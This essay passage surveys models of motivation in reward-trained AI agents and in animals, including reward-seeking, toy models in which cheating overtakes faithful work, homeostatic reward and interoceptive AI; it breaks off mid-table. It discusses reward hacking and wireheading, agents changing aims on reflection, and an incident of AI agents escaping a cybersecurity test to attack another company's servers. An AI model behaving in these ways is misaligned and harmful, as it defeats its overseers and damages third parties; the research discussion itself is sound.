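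Redwood Research gives a reason to expect agents to keep pursuing reward even when they think training is over. An agent that stops whenever it thinks training has ended will sometimes be wrong and lose reward, so training will correct this behavior. But if nothing in training ever made the agent confident that training had ended, it never stopped, and there was no such behavior to correct.

A reward-seeking drive might also weaken once the agent has what it wants, as hunger does after a meal. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs the reward they want so that their other motivations become relatively stronger. If the robot received full points whatever it did, its small drive to keep the battery usable could determine how it acts. Any harmful motivation it had would also become relatively stronger.

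Mallen also describes a "wireheader", an agent that wants certain internal activation patterns that tended to accompany success in training, much as people may want to feel happy. Someone who produced those patterns directly would satisfy the agent without changing anything outside it. A wireheading robot that had come to want the internal signal for "battery full" might be satisfied at 5% charge if a fault switched that signal on.

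### When reward-seeking might emerge

None of this says how likely training is to produce a reward-seeker. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, offers a toy mathematical model of the question. It sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that do not. The expected reward is

J = p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of such attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest. The essay calls l the *local skill*, since it comes from habits that suit one environment. The difference s − l is the *skill gap*.

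Suppose p is 0.01, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4. Reward-seeking attempts do better, so training makes them more common. But if p is a standard S-shaped function of the number that training adjusts, training changes that number at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l). This is about 0.002 here, compared with 0.05 if p were already 0.5. Meanwhile, 99% of the agent's attempts give it practice in the local skill. If l reaches 0.6 before p has grown much, reward-seeking stops spreading. But if the agent gets better at reward-seeking quickly enough, reward-seeking can win even if s and l start out equal.

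Training in more environments changes the result when reward-seeking carries over between them better than local skill does. If the robot trains in many buildings that each display their scoring rules by the entrance, learning to read the rules in one building helps in all the others, but learning one building's layout does not. Each extra building therefore strengthens reward-seeking everywhere but adds little to local skill in the other buildings.

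The essay used simulations with up to 10,000 environments to find the smallest number at which reward-seeking took over. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability p increased that number by about the same factor. The pattern held when environments differed from one another, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, and nobody has yet shown that they hold in real training. The essay proposes testing them on language models fine-tuned to have a known skill gap. It also assumes that practicing one kind of attempt never improves the other, an assumption it calls unrealistic.

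Another weakness is that the model divides attempts into only two kinds. As one reader pointed out, arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of following instructions and checking one's work. The model therefore gives a reason to expect varied training to favour general motivations over narrow ones, but not to expect it to favour reward-seeking over other general motivations.

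### What the agent brings to training

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it receives any reward, and that text may shape its motivations first. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence from Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned from the text.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the effect of training depends on the sort of character it suggests. For example, models trained to write insecure code can go on to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code no longer has this effect if the prompts ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it then suggests obedience instead of malice.

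This result fits the persona model well, but it is weak evidence against the behavioural selection model, because the AI models learned by imitating examples and had no reward to seek. The behavioural selection model can also explain why inoculation prompting should work in reinforcement learning, since the prompt allows a model that follows instructions to earn full reward. A model that can simulate many characters can presumably also simulate one who cares only about scores.

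Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show how starting tendencies and reward can work together. They analyse an agent that mixes several fixed patterns of behaviour, while training changes only the share of each. The push on each pattern is

w(r − R)

where w is the pattern's current share, r is its average reward and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Suppose an honest pattern has a share of 0.3, a reward-seeking pattern has 0.2, and both earn 1. The remaining 0.5 fails and earns 0, so R is 0.5. The honest pattern gets a push of 0.15 and the reward-seeking one a push of 0.10. The researchers proved that, among patterns that earn the highest reward, whichever starts out more common keeps gaining on the others.

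They also tested the idea on a small language model. They first taught it to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

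The model could clearly still answer the B questions, because they were the same questions. Reward had changed which pattern it used. Since the researchers had put both patterns into the model, the experiment can't show how often ordinary training works like this. But it does support the objection in one respect. If pretraining leaves a model with a strong honest tendency and hardly any reward-seeking, and both earn the same reward, more training should widen the gap between them.

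### Training that stops short of the best score

When the rewards differ, starting tendencies give less protection. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, published in July 2026 by the AI safety research group Geodesic, considers an agent that can attempt tasks faithfully or cheat. Faithful attempts succeed 80% of the time, and cheating always works. The same formula applies if the agent rarely cheats at first.

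| Stage | Share of faithful attempts | Share of cheating | Average reward | Push on faithful attempts | Push on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.26 | +0.162 | +0.015 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.81 | −0.010 | +0.010 |

Early in training, faithful attempts are reinforced about eleven times as strongly as cheating because the agent makes more of them. Once the average reward rises above 0.8, faithful attempts earn less than average and start to become less likely. With enough training, the agent always ends up cheating.

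Real training may stop long before that. Mallen accepts this and points out that many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward. An agent that loses reward early on for a clumsy cheat may also never try a subtler one, just as the robot that never docks can't find out that docking now earns reward.

Mallen answers by treating fitness as evidence and loosely comparing training with Bayesian updating. If reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 99 relative to the intended motivation, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 20, the odds become 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. The intended motivation is still more likely, but reward-seeking has become a serious possibility. This seems a fair answer, though the forecast depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The answer also implies that the prediction should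 grow more accurate as developers train harder on flawed rewards.

### Motivations that change on reflection

Both models treat motivations as products of training, but a capable agent might also change its aims by thinking about them. Oliver Habryka noted in a comment that Mallen's essay does not cover such reflection, which Habryka expected to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. In May 2026 Mallen called this the model's most important omission and wrote that reflection might even be the dominant influence, but still considered the model useful for the short to medium term. Mallen compared AIs with people, who get many of their motivations from culture, which has changed much faster than their genes.

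Reward-seeking may be especially likely to change in this way. If an agent has always pursued reward and then finds convincing evidence that nobody is scoring it, it is unclear what it should want. Redwood Research suggests that it might keep acting as if it were in training, act on its other drives, or start to reconsider its aims. Redwood Research adds that a long-term aim gives an agent a reason to preserve and spread that aim, whereas a desire for immediate reward does not. Even a slight long-term aim could therefore become dominant after many rounds of reflection.

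The evidence so far is thin. Mallen cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" as the trait spread through posts. This case shows that a trait can spread while a model is in use, but not that a reward-seeker would adopt a new aim through its own reasoning. If a reward-seeker did, it could pass a revaluation test on its first day of work and fail the same test a month later, without any training in between.

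## The view that current need resets the value of learned cues

According to incentive salience theory, an agent can start to want something without receiving new reward or changing its beliefs. Learning stores what a cue predicts, and the agent's current state determines how strongly the cue attracts it. A change of state therefore takes effect the next time the agent encounters the cue. If the delivery robot worked like this, it would have learned during training that the charger's blinking light predicts external power, and at 5% charge the light would begin to attract it.

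The theory concerns *Pavlovian* learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another regardless of what the animal does. A rat learns this way when it hears a tone before every squirt of sugar water and the squirt comes whether or not the rat moves.

### From drives to incentives

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought of hunger and thirst mainly as unpleasant states that an animal acts to relieve. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, traces an alternative view to Bindra, who proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract, and Toates, who added that this power depends on the state of the body. On this view, the smell of food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one.

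Berridge calls this attraction "wanting" and distinguishes it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer "wanted" to eat, but they still licked their lips at a sweet taste as normal rats do. Drugs that block dopamine reduced people's wish for more of a food or drug, but not the pleasure they reported from it.

In an experiment that Berridge describes, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them and could then pour themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after neutral ones, and less after angry faces, although their reported mood did not change. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty. This fits the idea that thirst multiplies the effect of other influences on the drink's appeal.

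### A factor for the current state

Zhang and colleagues turned the theory into a formula. They start with the value V that temporal-difference learning has stored for a cue and adjust it by κ (kappa), a positive number that represents the current state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and the cue attracts exactly as much as its stored value. Hunger raises κ for food cues above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. The adjustment takes one of two forms:

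multiplicative: adjusted value = κ × V

additive: adjusted value = V + log κ

In their simulations, the value of a cue for unpleasantly salty water settles at about −1.3. The table shows how each form changes this value, using the natural logarithm because their simulated reversals require it.

| κ | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.61 |
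| 4 | −5.2 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0.31 |

The multiplicative form can make a disgusting cue more or less disgusting but never attractive, because multiplying a negative value by a positive κ always gives a negative value. The additive form makes the cue attractive once log κ exceeds 1.3, or κ exceeds about 3.7. Zhang and colleagues therefore use multiplication when a need makes something good better, and addition when a need reverses a cue's value.

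Zhang and colleagues considered letting the multiplier κ be negative but rejected the idea because it would reverse the order of preferences. Suppose three foods have values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and illness then makes all of them unpleasant. Multiplying by −1 gives −1, −0.5 and −0.1, so the old favourite becomes the worst. Subtracting 1.2 gives −0.2, −0.7 and −1.1, so the favourite is still the least unpleasant. Zhang and colleagues think real reversals are often more like the subtraction.

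Each appetite has its own κ. A salt shortage changes the appeal of cues for salt but not of cues for sugar, although a change in one appetite can sometimes affect the cues for another. The shortage does not change the stored value, so when the shortage ends and κ returns to 1, the salt cue is worth −1.3 again without relearning. A motivation that followed a need in this way would be robust in both directions, appearing when the need arises and disappearing when it ends.

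### Why a need may change only the nearest cue

The full multiplicative formula applies κ only to the reward that is about to arrive:

adjusted value of s = κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the agent expects immediately, and V(s′) is the unadjusted value of the next state. Suppose a rat hears one tone, then a second tone, and then gets sugar water worth 1. With γ at 0.9, the second tone is worth 1 and the first is worth 0.9. If κ rises to 2, the second tone becomes worth 2, but the first stays at 0.9 because no sugar follows it directly.

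Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment with this sequence of two cues and sugar. The researchers gave some rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, which makes the dopamine system more reactive for a long time, and waited a month. They then recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that passes on signals about reward. In untreated rats, these neurons fired most at the first cue, which provides the most new information about what is coming. In treated rats, firing shifted towards the second cue, starting the first time that cue was presented in the new state. The response to the sugar itself stayed the same.

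This supports the formula if rats want the second cue most, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. The rats' behaviour gives this assumption some support, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish more often during the second cue than during the first.

Suppose the charger is worth −1 to the robot and the corridor leading to it is worth −0.9. With the additive form of the formula, κ could make the charger attractive at 5% charge, but the corridor would keep its stored value. The robot would dock if it happened to be next to the charger, but it wouldn't set out for it. Zhang and colleagues themselves compare their model to planning a single step ahead.

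They also think "wanting" in animals is this short-sighted. When experimenters injected amphetamine into a rat's nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, the rat pressed a lever for sugar more than usual, but only while it could hear the cue. If the rat had worked out by planning that sugar was now worth more, it should have kept pressing after the cue ended.

### Predicting the outcome itself

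An agent that stores only a cue's value, such as −1.3, cannot tell whether salt, a bitter taste or an electric shock produced it, and so cannot tell which κ to apply. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that the κ model describes how a cue's value changes but does not explain how a brain could change it. To use the full formula, an agent must know which reward is coming, how much it contributes to the cue's value, and what will happen afterwards. In their view, this knowledge already amounts to a model of the world.

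Probability raises a similar problem. Suppose one cue always comes before salty water, while another does so one time in ten and so has a stored value of only −0.13. With κ at 5, adding log κ to both stored values gives 0.31 for the reliable cue and 1.48 for the unreliable one, although an animal that needs salt should value the reliable cue more. Adding log κ to the salt's own value first, and then multiplying by each cue's probability, gives 0.31 and 0.03. But this requires the animal to have learned the probability separately from the value.

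Dayan and Berridge propose that animals do learn such things, and that Pavlovian predictions can be model-based. In simplified form, the value of a cue is then

value of cue = Σ P(outcome | cue) × worth(outcome, current state)

where the sum runs over the outcomes that might follow. Experience supplies the probabilities, and a change in bodily state alters only the worth of each outcome.

Experiments on *blocking* suggest that animals predict more than value. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenters then add a tone to the light, the rat learns little about the tone because the food is no surprise. If they also switch to a different food that the rat values equally, the rat does learn about the tone. The switch would not surprise a learner that predicted only value.

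The formula doesn't explain how an animal knows what an outcome is worth in a state it has never been in. A rat in its first salt shortage has only unpleasant memories of very salty water, so if it planned from memory, it would avoid the water. Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has yet proposed a complete algorithm. They suspect that evolution built part of the answer into regions below the cortex, because rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned when they need salt.

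The simplest mechanism considered is Pavlov's idea of *stimulus substitution*, in which a cue partly activates the brain regions that respond to the reward itself. If those regions respond favourably to salt when the body lacks it, a cue for salt becomes attractive without any planning. Pigeons, for example, peck at a lit key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water. But the substitution is never complete. A hungry rat that learns to expect food when another rat appears will approach and groom the other rat rather than try to eat it.

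A correct prediction may also fail to control behaviour. Dayan and Berridge describe a proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan that a planner in an unfamiliar state may work out an outcome's new value, but with uncertainty. Habits are unaffected by the unfamiliar state, so they can control behaviour until the animal tries the outcome and becomes more certain of its value. Similarly, a cached aversion might override the robot's planner when the planner selects docking.

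### Benefits and costs in separate pathways

A single action can be useful in one state and harmful in another. van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, define motivation, m, as the desired level of some resource minus its current level. If an action supplies an amount r, its usefulness is

U = mr − r²/2

The first term is larger when the animal is further below the desired level. The second is the penalty for taking in too much and does not depend on the animal's state.

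Suppose the robot's battery should be at 80% and each docking adds 20 percentage points. If we count charge in units of ten points, r is 2. At 5% charge, m is 7.5, so docking is worth 15 − 2 = 13. At 75%, m is 0.5, so docking is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and the robot should stay away.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, contain a "Go" pathway that promotes actions and a "Nogo" pathway that suppresses them. In the model, learning stores r in the Go pathway and r²/2 in the Nogo pathway. Dopamine signals the current motivation by strengthening Go and weakening Nogo:

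output = D × Go − (1 − D) × Nogo, where D = m/(1 + m)

In the robot, both pathways store a value of 2. At 5% charge, D is about 0.88 and the output is about 1.5, which favours docking. At 75%, D is about 0.33 and the output is about −0.7, although both stored values are still 2.

The difficulty is getting the pathways to learn the right values. In one version of the model, each learning step changes the Go pathway in proportion to m. Simulated animals whose motivation varied from trial to trial learned both values correctly, but those whose motivation was always low learned mostly about harms. A robot that trained only at its desired charge level, where m is zero, would never change its Go value. If that value started at zero, the robot would still predict only harm from docking when its charge fell to 5%.

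van Swieten and Bogacz designed a simpler version of the model to explain recordings by Cone and colleagues. Some of the rats in that experiment learned about a salt cue while their salt levels were normal. When they were later short of salt, their dopamine neurons responded to the salt itself but not to the cue, as if they had learned almost nothing about it. In this version, the stored value changes in proportion to m². With a learning rate of 0.1, fifty lessons at m = 0.2 take it only 18% of the way to the correct number, whereas at m = 2 it gets there almost completely.

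This is hard to reconcile with the rats that went straight to a salt cue in their first shortage, since those rats had also learned the cue when they didn't need salt. Both findings could be right if different parts of the brain control approach and these dopamine responses, but the model does not include such a division.

### A separate value for each type of reward

In the reward bases model of Millidge and colleagues, an agent keeps one stored value for each type of reward and combines them according to its current needs:

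V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here x is the agent's situation, V₁ might be the amount of food the agent expects to receive, V₂ the amount of water, and m₁ and m₂ how much it needs of each. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can train each Vᵢ using a separate prediction error. When a need changes, the total changes immediately.

Suppose the robot has separate values for points and external power. It is at a junction two steps from a charger and two steps from a delivery desk. Docking costs 1 point and supplies 1 unit of power, a delivery earns 1 point, and γ is 0.9. Ignoring later rewards, the route to the charger has a value of −0.9 for points and 0.9 for power, and the route to the desk has a value of 0.9 for points and 0 for power. The designers fix the weight on points at 1 and set the weight on power to three times the fraction of the battery that is empty.

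| Battery charge | Weight on power | Value of route to charger | Value of route to desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 2.85 | 1.67 | 0.9 |

The robot chooses the charger once its battery falls below about 33%, even though it has never been low on charge and still expects to lose a point. Unlike the κ formula, this formula also makes the route to the charger attractive, because the stored value for power has already spread back along the route.

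The result depends on several design choices. If the weight on power equalled the missing share of the battery, instead of three times that share, the route to the charger would be worth −0.05 at 5% charge and the robot would never prefer it to a delivery. The designers must therefore decide in advance how many points a unit of power is worth.

Designers must also choose what the robot measures. A rat can taste salt when it doesn't need any, but a full battery may take in no charge. If the robot trained with a full battery and recorded only how much charge it gained, it would learn that the charger supplies nothing. It would need a sensor that detects external power at its terminals even when the battery is full.

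The stored values also depend on the robot's habits during training. If it took the route towards the charger but docked only one time in ten, its stored values for that route would be −0.09 and 0.09. At 5% charge, the total would be about 0.17, less than the 0.9 for a delivery. Successor representations have the same weakness, because they also reflect where the agent used to go. Millidge and colleagues compared reward bases with successor representations in a simulated room where one of three objects was valuable at a time. Both adapted quickly when a different object became valuable, though they still needed some retraining. The reward bases agent stored 108 numbers, a twelfth as many as the successor agent.

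If the brain works this way, different dopamine neurons should respond to different types of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that saw cues for juice or banana. In seven of them, the response depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey valued it. When the researchers shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times, no shuffle produced as many as seven such neurons. Most of the neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of types, which a more complicated version of the model allows. This support is preliminary because it comes from one monkey and so few neurons.

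Another experiment supports the idea that a change in need changes predictions immediately. Rats ate their fill of either food pellets or sugar and then saw a lever that usually delivered one of them. On the first trial, before they received anything, the lever for the reward they had just eaten produced a smaller dopamine response. But fullness, unlike a first salt shortage, was presumably familiar to the rats.

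Millidge and colleagues conclude that animals can adjust to a new need without a model of the world, contrary to what Dayan and Berridge argue. Dayan and Berridge seem right that a brain must store which type of reward is coming, but it can do this by keeping a separate value for each type, without storing which situation leads to which. The two proposals differ when a change affects only some rewards of the same type. If an animal had a single value for food, eating its fill of grain would lower its interest in grain and sugar pellets equally, whereas a model could let it treat the two differently.

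The theories also conflict on how strongly an animal should want different amounts of something it used to dislike. Suppose a rat has learned cues for weak, medium and strong salt solutions, which supply 1, 2 and 3 units of salt, and then becomes short of salt for the first time.

- In the additive κ model, the cue for weak salt should attract it most, because that cue was the least unpleasant before and all three gain equally.
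- Reward bases predict that it will prefer the cue for strong salt, which promises the most of what it needs.
- With m at 2, the formula of van Swieten and Bogacz gives 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the rat should prefer medium salt.

### Learned predictors and innate circuits

Byrnes no longer stands by all of the 2020 essay on salt-starved rats. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which Byrnes wrote in 2024, explicitly assigns separate roles to learned predictors and to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

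Hundreds of small predictors each learn to anticipate a particular bodily event, such as tasting salt or feeling sick. Innate circuits apply rules to these predictions. One rule might be that if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive, the animal should go ahead with whatever it is thinking of doing. When a rat becomes short of salt, its salt predictor produces the same output as before, but the innate circuits now respond favourably to it.

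A much larger predictor estimates how good or bad things are overall. It learns from experience, much like a cached value, so a rat must have drunk while thirsty before the predictor can learn that drinking is especially good in that state. Byrnes uses this to explain why thirsty rats failed to favour a lever for sugar water. The rats had innate circuits ready to respond to a drink and had learned that the lever led to one, but no small predictor connected the two when they were deciding whether to press.

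Byrnes suggests this is because the small predictors respond mainly to what is about to happen, so even a few extra steps or seconds between the lever and the drink may be too many. A 1992 experiment by Balleine fits this well. Rats learned while hungry to press a lever to get access to food behind a flap. When they were later full, they still pressed the lever often but did not go through the flap. Rats that had learned while full did the reverse when hungry, pressing slowly but opening the flap often. The smell of food near the flap could have contributed, but a later experiment also found that rats needed direct experience of the new state more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

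In January 2026 Byrnes added that this explanation was too simple. Byrnes's example is the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday and was later sick from drinking too much wine. The next morning Dickinson went to buy more watermelon and felt nauseous only when close to the stalls. But after Dickinson gagged on the fruit, even the distant prospect of eating it would probably have been nauseating. People, at least, can therefore make some specific bodily predictions further ahead than Byrnes had suggested.

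Byrnes also objects to calling the response to salt "model-based", because an innate rule about salt does not predict anything, unlike the cortex's learned model, which can predict the results of jumping into a lake. The objection is partly about words, but it matters for building agents because a better world model would not give a robot the rule that power is good when the battery is low.

### What the designers would have to supply

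None of these mechanisms lets an agent discover a need from nothing. Each leaves something for evolution or a designer to provide:

| Account | What learning supplies | What must already be there |
|---|---|---|
| κ model of Zhang and colleagues | The value of each cue | A κ for each need, and a way to match it to the right cues |
| Dayan and Berridge | Which outcomes follow a cue | A way to judge those outcomes in an unfamiliar state |
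| van Swieten and Bogacz | The benefits and costs of each action | A desired level, and a measure of how far the agent is from it |
| Reward bases of Millidge and colleagues | How much of each type of reward to expect | The list of reward types, sensors for them, and weights that follow need |
| Byrnes | Predictions of specific bodily events | Rules that judge these predictions by bodily state |

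These requirements are easy to meet for a battery, because designers know that the robot will need power and can measure its charge, but they are harder to meet for a need that nobody foresaw. If the robot's motor began to overheat and the designers had included no value for cooling, changing the weights would not make it seek a cool room.

An agent built in any of these ways also responds to its internal signal of a need, and that signal can be wrong. Berridge reports that some newer Parkinson's drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors cause compulsions such as gambling or shopping in at least 15% of patients. The compulsions usually decline when doctors reduce or stop the drug. In the κ model's terms, the drug raises κ although the patient has no greater need to gamble. In the reward bases example, a battery gauge stuck at 5% would keep sending the robot back to the charger even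 when its battery was full. A gauge stuck at 100% would set the weight on power to zero, and the robot would let its battery run flat.

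## The view that reward should be defined as meeting a need

The delivery robot lost a point whenever it docked, however low its battery was. A fourth view is that the scoring itself was the mistake. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* keeps the usual learning methods but calculates reward from the agent's internal state, so that charging earns a large reward when the battery is low and none when it is full. The name comes from *homeostasis*, the way a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

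The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in the 1940s that animals act to reduce their drives. Critics pointed out that animals often eat and drink before they have any deficit. Animals also work for a light that predicts food, although the light reduces no drive. Food delivered straight into a vein does reduce a drive, but it does not reward them. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) offered a mathematical version of Hull's theory meant to answer these criticisms.

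### Reward as a reduction in drive

The theory describes the internal state H as a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on. Each has a *set point*, written h*, which is the level the agent is built to maintain. *Drive* is a single number for how far the variables are from their set points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If an event changes the internal state by K, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

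r = D(H) − D(H + K)

When there is one variable and n is twice m, drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal supplies 30 units.

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,400 | 2,500 | +3,900 |
| 40 | 3,600 | 900 | +2,700 |
| 70 | 900 | 0 | +900 |
| 85 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 400 | −300 |

The same meal is worth most to the hungriest animal and does harm at 90 because it overshoots the set point. The usefulness formula in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, mr − r²/2, is exactly half of this reward. That model also covers how the brain might adjust values it has already learned, whereas Keramati and Gutkin focus mainly on the reward an agent learns from.

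One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Let n be 4 and m be 2, and suppose the animal at level 40 is also 80 units short of water. The meal now lowers drive from about 7,343 to 6,463, so its reward is about 880 instead of 2,700. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that one need can suppress interest in meeting other needs, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

### Why seeking this reward keeps the agent near its set point

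The central result of the theory is that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set point. Let D₀ be the agent's drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on its drive after each step. The discounted sum of its rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting the terms gives

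discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the agent can increase the left side only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. On a finite path, the last drive appears only once and does not fit the pattern, so Keramati and Gutkin consider paths that end at the set point, where drive is zero. On an infinite path, this last term shrinks to zero as long as drive stays bounded.

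Suppose the robot is at 40% charge, its set point is 100%, and one step at a fast charger fills the battery. If it docks at once, its drive falls from 3,600 to zero and it earns 3,600. If it first runs an errand that takes it down to 30%, its drive rises to 4,900 before it docks. With γ at 0.9, its discounted total is then −1,300 + 0.9 × 4,900 = 3,110. The formula gives the same answer, since 3,600 − 0.1 × 4,900 = 3,110.

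With γ at 1, both plans would earn 3,600. A later fall in drive could fully offset any earlier rise, so a robot whose battery nearly ran flat would score as well as one whose battery never did. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills in which only the heights of the start and finish count. They conclude that this kind of reward can keep an agent stable only if the agent discounts future rewards.

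Designers often set γ close to 1. At 0.99, running the errand first reduces the robot's discounted reward by only 49, so a modest bonus for the errand would outweigh the loss. The proof still holds for the drive-based reward alone, but that reward protects the battery less reliably once designers add others.

Yoshida and colleagues note a link with *reward shaping*, a technique in which designers add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. For a step from drive D to drive D′, the reward splits into two parts:

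D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The bracketed term is the shaping reward, which gives the agent early credit for moving in the right direction. The remainder is a small penalty for whatever drive is left, and this penalty determines the best policy.

All of this concerns the best possible policy for a given drive function. A learning agent may not find that policy, and the designers may have chosen the wrong set points.

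### Caution and preparation

A squared drive makes an agent cautious. At level 40, a guaranteed 30 units of food gives a reward of 2,700. A gamble with equal chances of 60 units and nothing supplies the same amount of food on average, but its reward is 3,600 or 0, which averages 1,800. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent chose between two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply. The robot would likewise prefer a reliable charger to one that gave twice as much power half the time.

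The theory also explains why an agent might act before it has any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue. The animals' temperature fell clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, apparently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

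Suppose the robot's set point is 80% and an errand will use 30 percentage points of charge. If it leaves at 80%, its drive is 0 before the errand and 900 after it. If it first charges to 95%, its drive is 225 both before and after. With γ at 0.9, the discounted drives total 810 if it leaves at once and about 428 if it charges first. The robot should therefore accept a small penalty now to avoid a larger one later. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as a biological example, since a temporary rise in temperature can help the body defeat an infection.

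Keramati and Gutkin argue that incentive salience theory can't explain such preparation. When the cue arrives, the animal's temperature is still normal, so a factor that depends on current need has nothing to amplify. This is a fair objection to the κ formula, but a weaker one against accounts in which the animal predicts the coming drop.

### The case for building AI this way

In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that AI safety can learn from brains, in which a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites a July 2026 incident in which roughly 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but it went back to work when another urged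 it on.

Zador says that a system "knows" an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and "cares" if the fact changes what it does. By this definition, a robot that reads 5% on its battery gauge and drives past the charger knows that its battery is low but doesn't care. A need-based reward is one way to try to make it care. The analogy with hunger is looser for the agents at OpenAI, because avoiding harm to another company is not a bodily level that sensors can measure.

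The most developed proposal is *interoceptive AI*, named after interoception, the sensing of the body's own condition. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, set out the framework in a preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final article in August 2026. It asks designers to do three things:

- separate internal variables from external ones, so that each set changes by its own rules;
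- let the two sets affect each other only through selected links, as skin lets the weather affect body temperature;
- calculate the primary reward from the internal variables.

Lee and colleagues call the internal state a "universal and valuable context". A robot may not recognize any landmarks in a new building, but its battery gauge means the same thing there. The internal state could also regulate how the agent learns. A hungry animal tends to return to food it knows about, while a well-fed one is freer to explore, and a robot might do the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that stable internal signals could also help a network keep old knowledge when it learns something new. These benefits are mostly proposals, and the preprint leaves open how to build the exploration mechanism into deep neural networks.

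Robots already respond to low batteries and hot motors through fixed rules. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press release on the article, describes how the new framework would let such conditions influence learning too. For example, a robot with a damaged part could learn to put less stress on it and to avoid routes where it had collided before. The researchers have built a simulated survival world to test such agents. They warn against treating internal regulation as evidence of consciousness.

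In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) propose extending the idea to language models that also handle images. They suggest that safety could emerge if people and models were sensitive to the same kinds of internal variables, but acknowledge that nobody has yet given such models internal regulation in the biological sense. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) show experimentally why this sharing matters. Their simulated agents rarely passed food to a hungry partner when they could only observe its energy level, but often did so when the partner's drive counted as part of their own.

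An agent serves only the needs in its drive function, which is a problem for the delivery robot too. If its reward depended on charge alone, its best policy would be to stay on the charger forever. AlphaGalileo reports that the researchers see no necessary conflict between internal needs and an assigned mission, because a planetary rover that pauses when it overheats can finish its mission later. This justifies looking after the machine but doesn't give the machine a reason to start work.

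### Needs that can be satisfied

One answer is to treat the work as a need as well. Suppose the robot's drive is

D = (100 − charge)² + 100 × (parcels waiting)²

A delivery uses 5 percentage points of charge, and one docking adds up to 30. The immediate rewards are then:

| Situation | Deliver a parcel | Dock |
|---|---|---|
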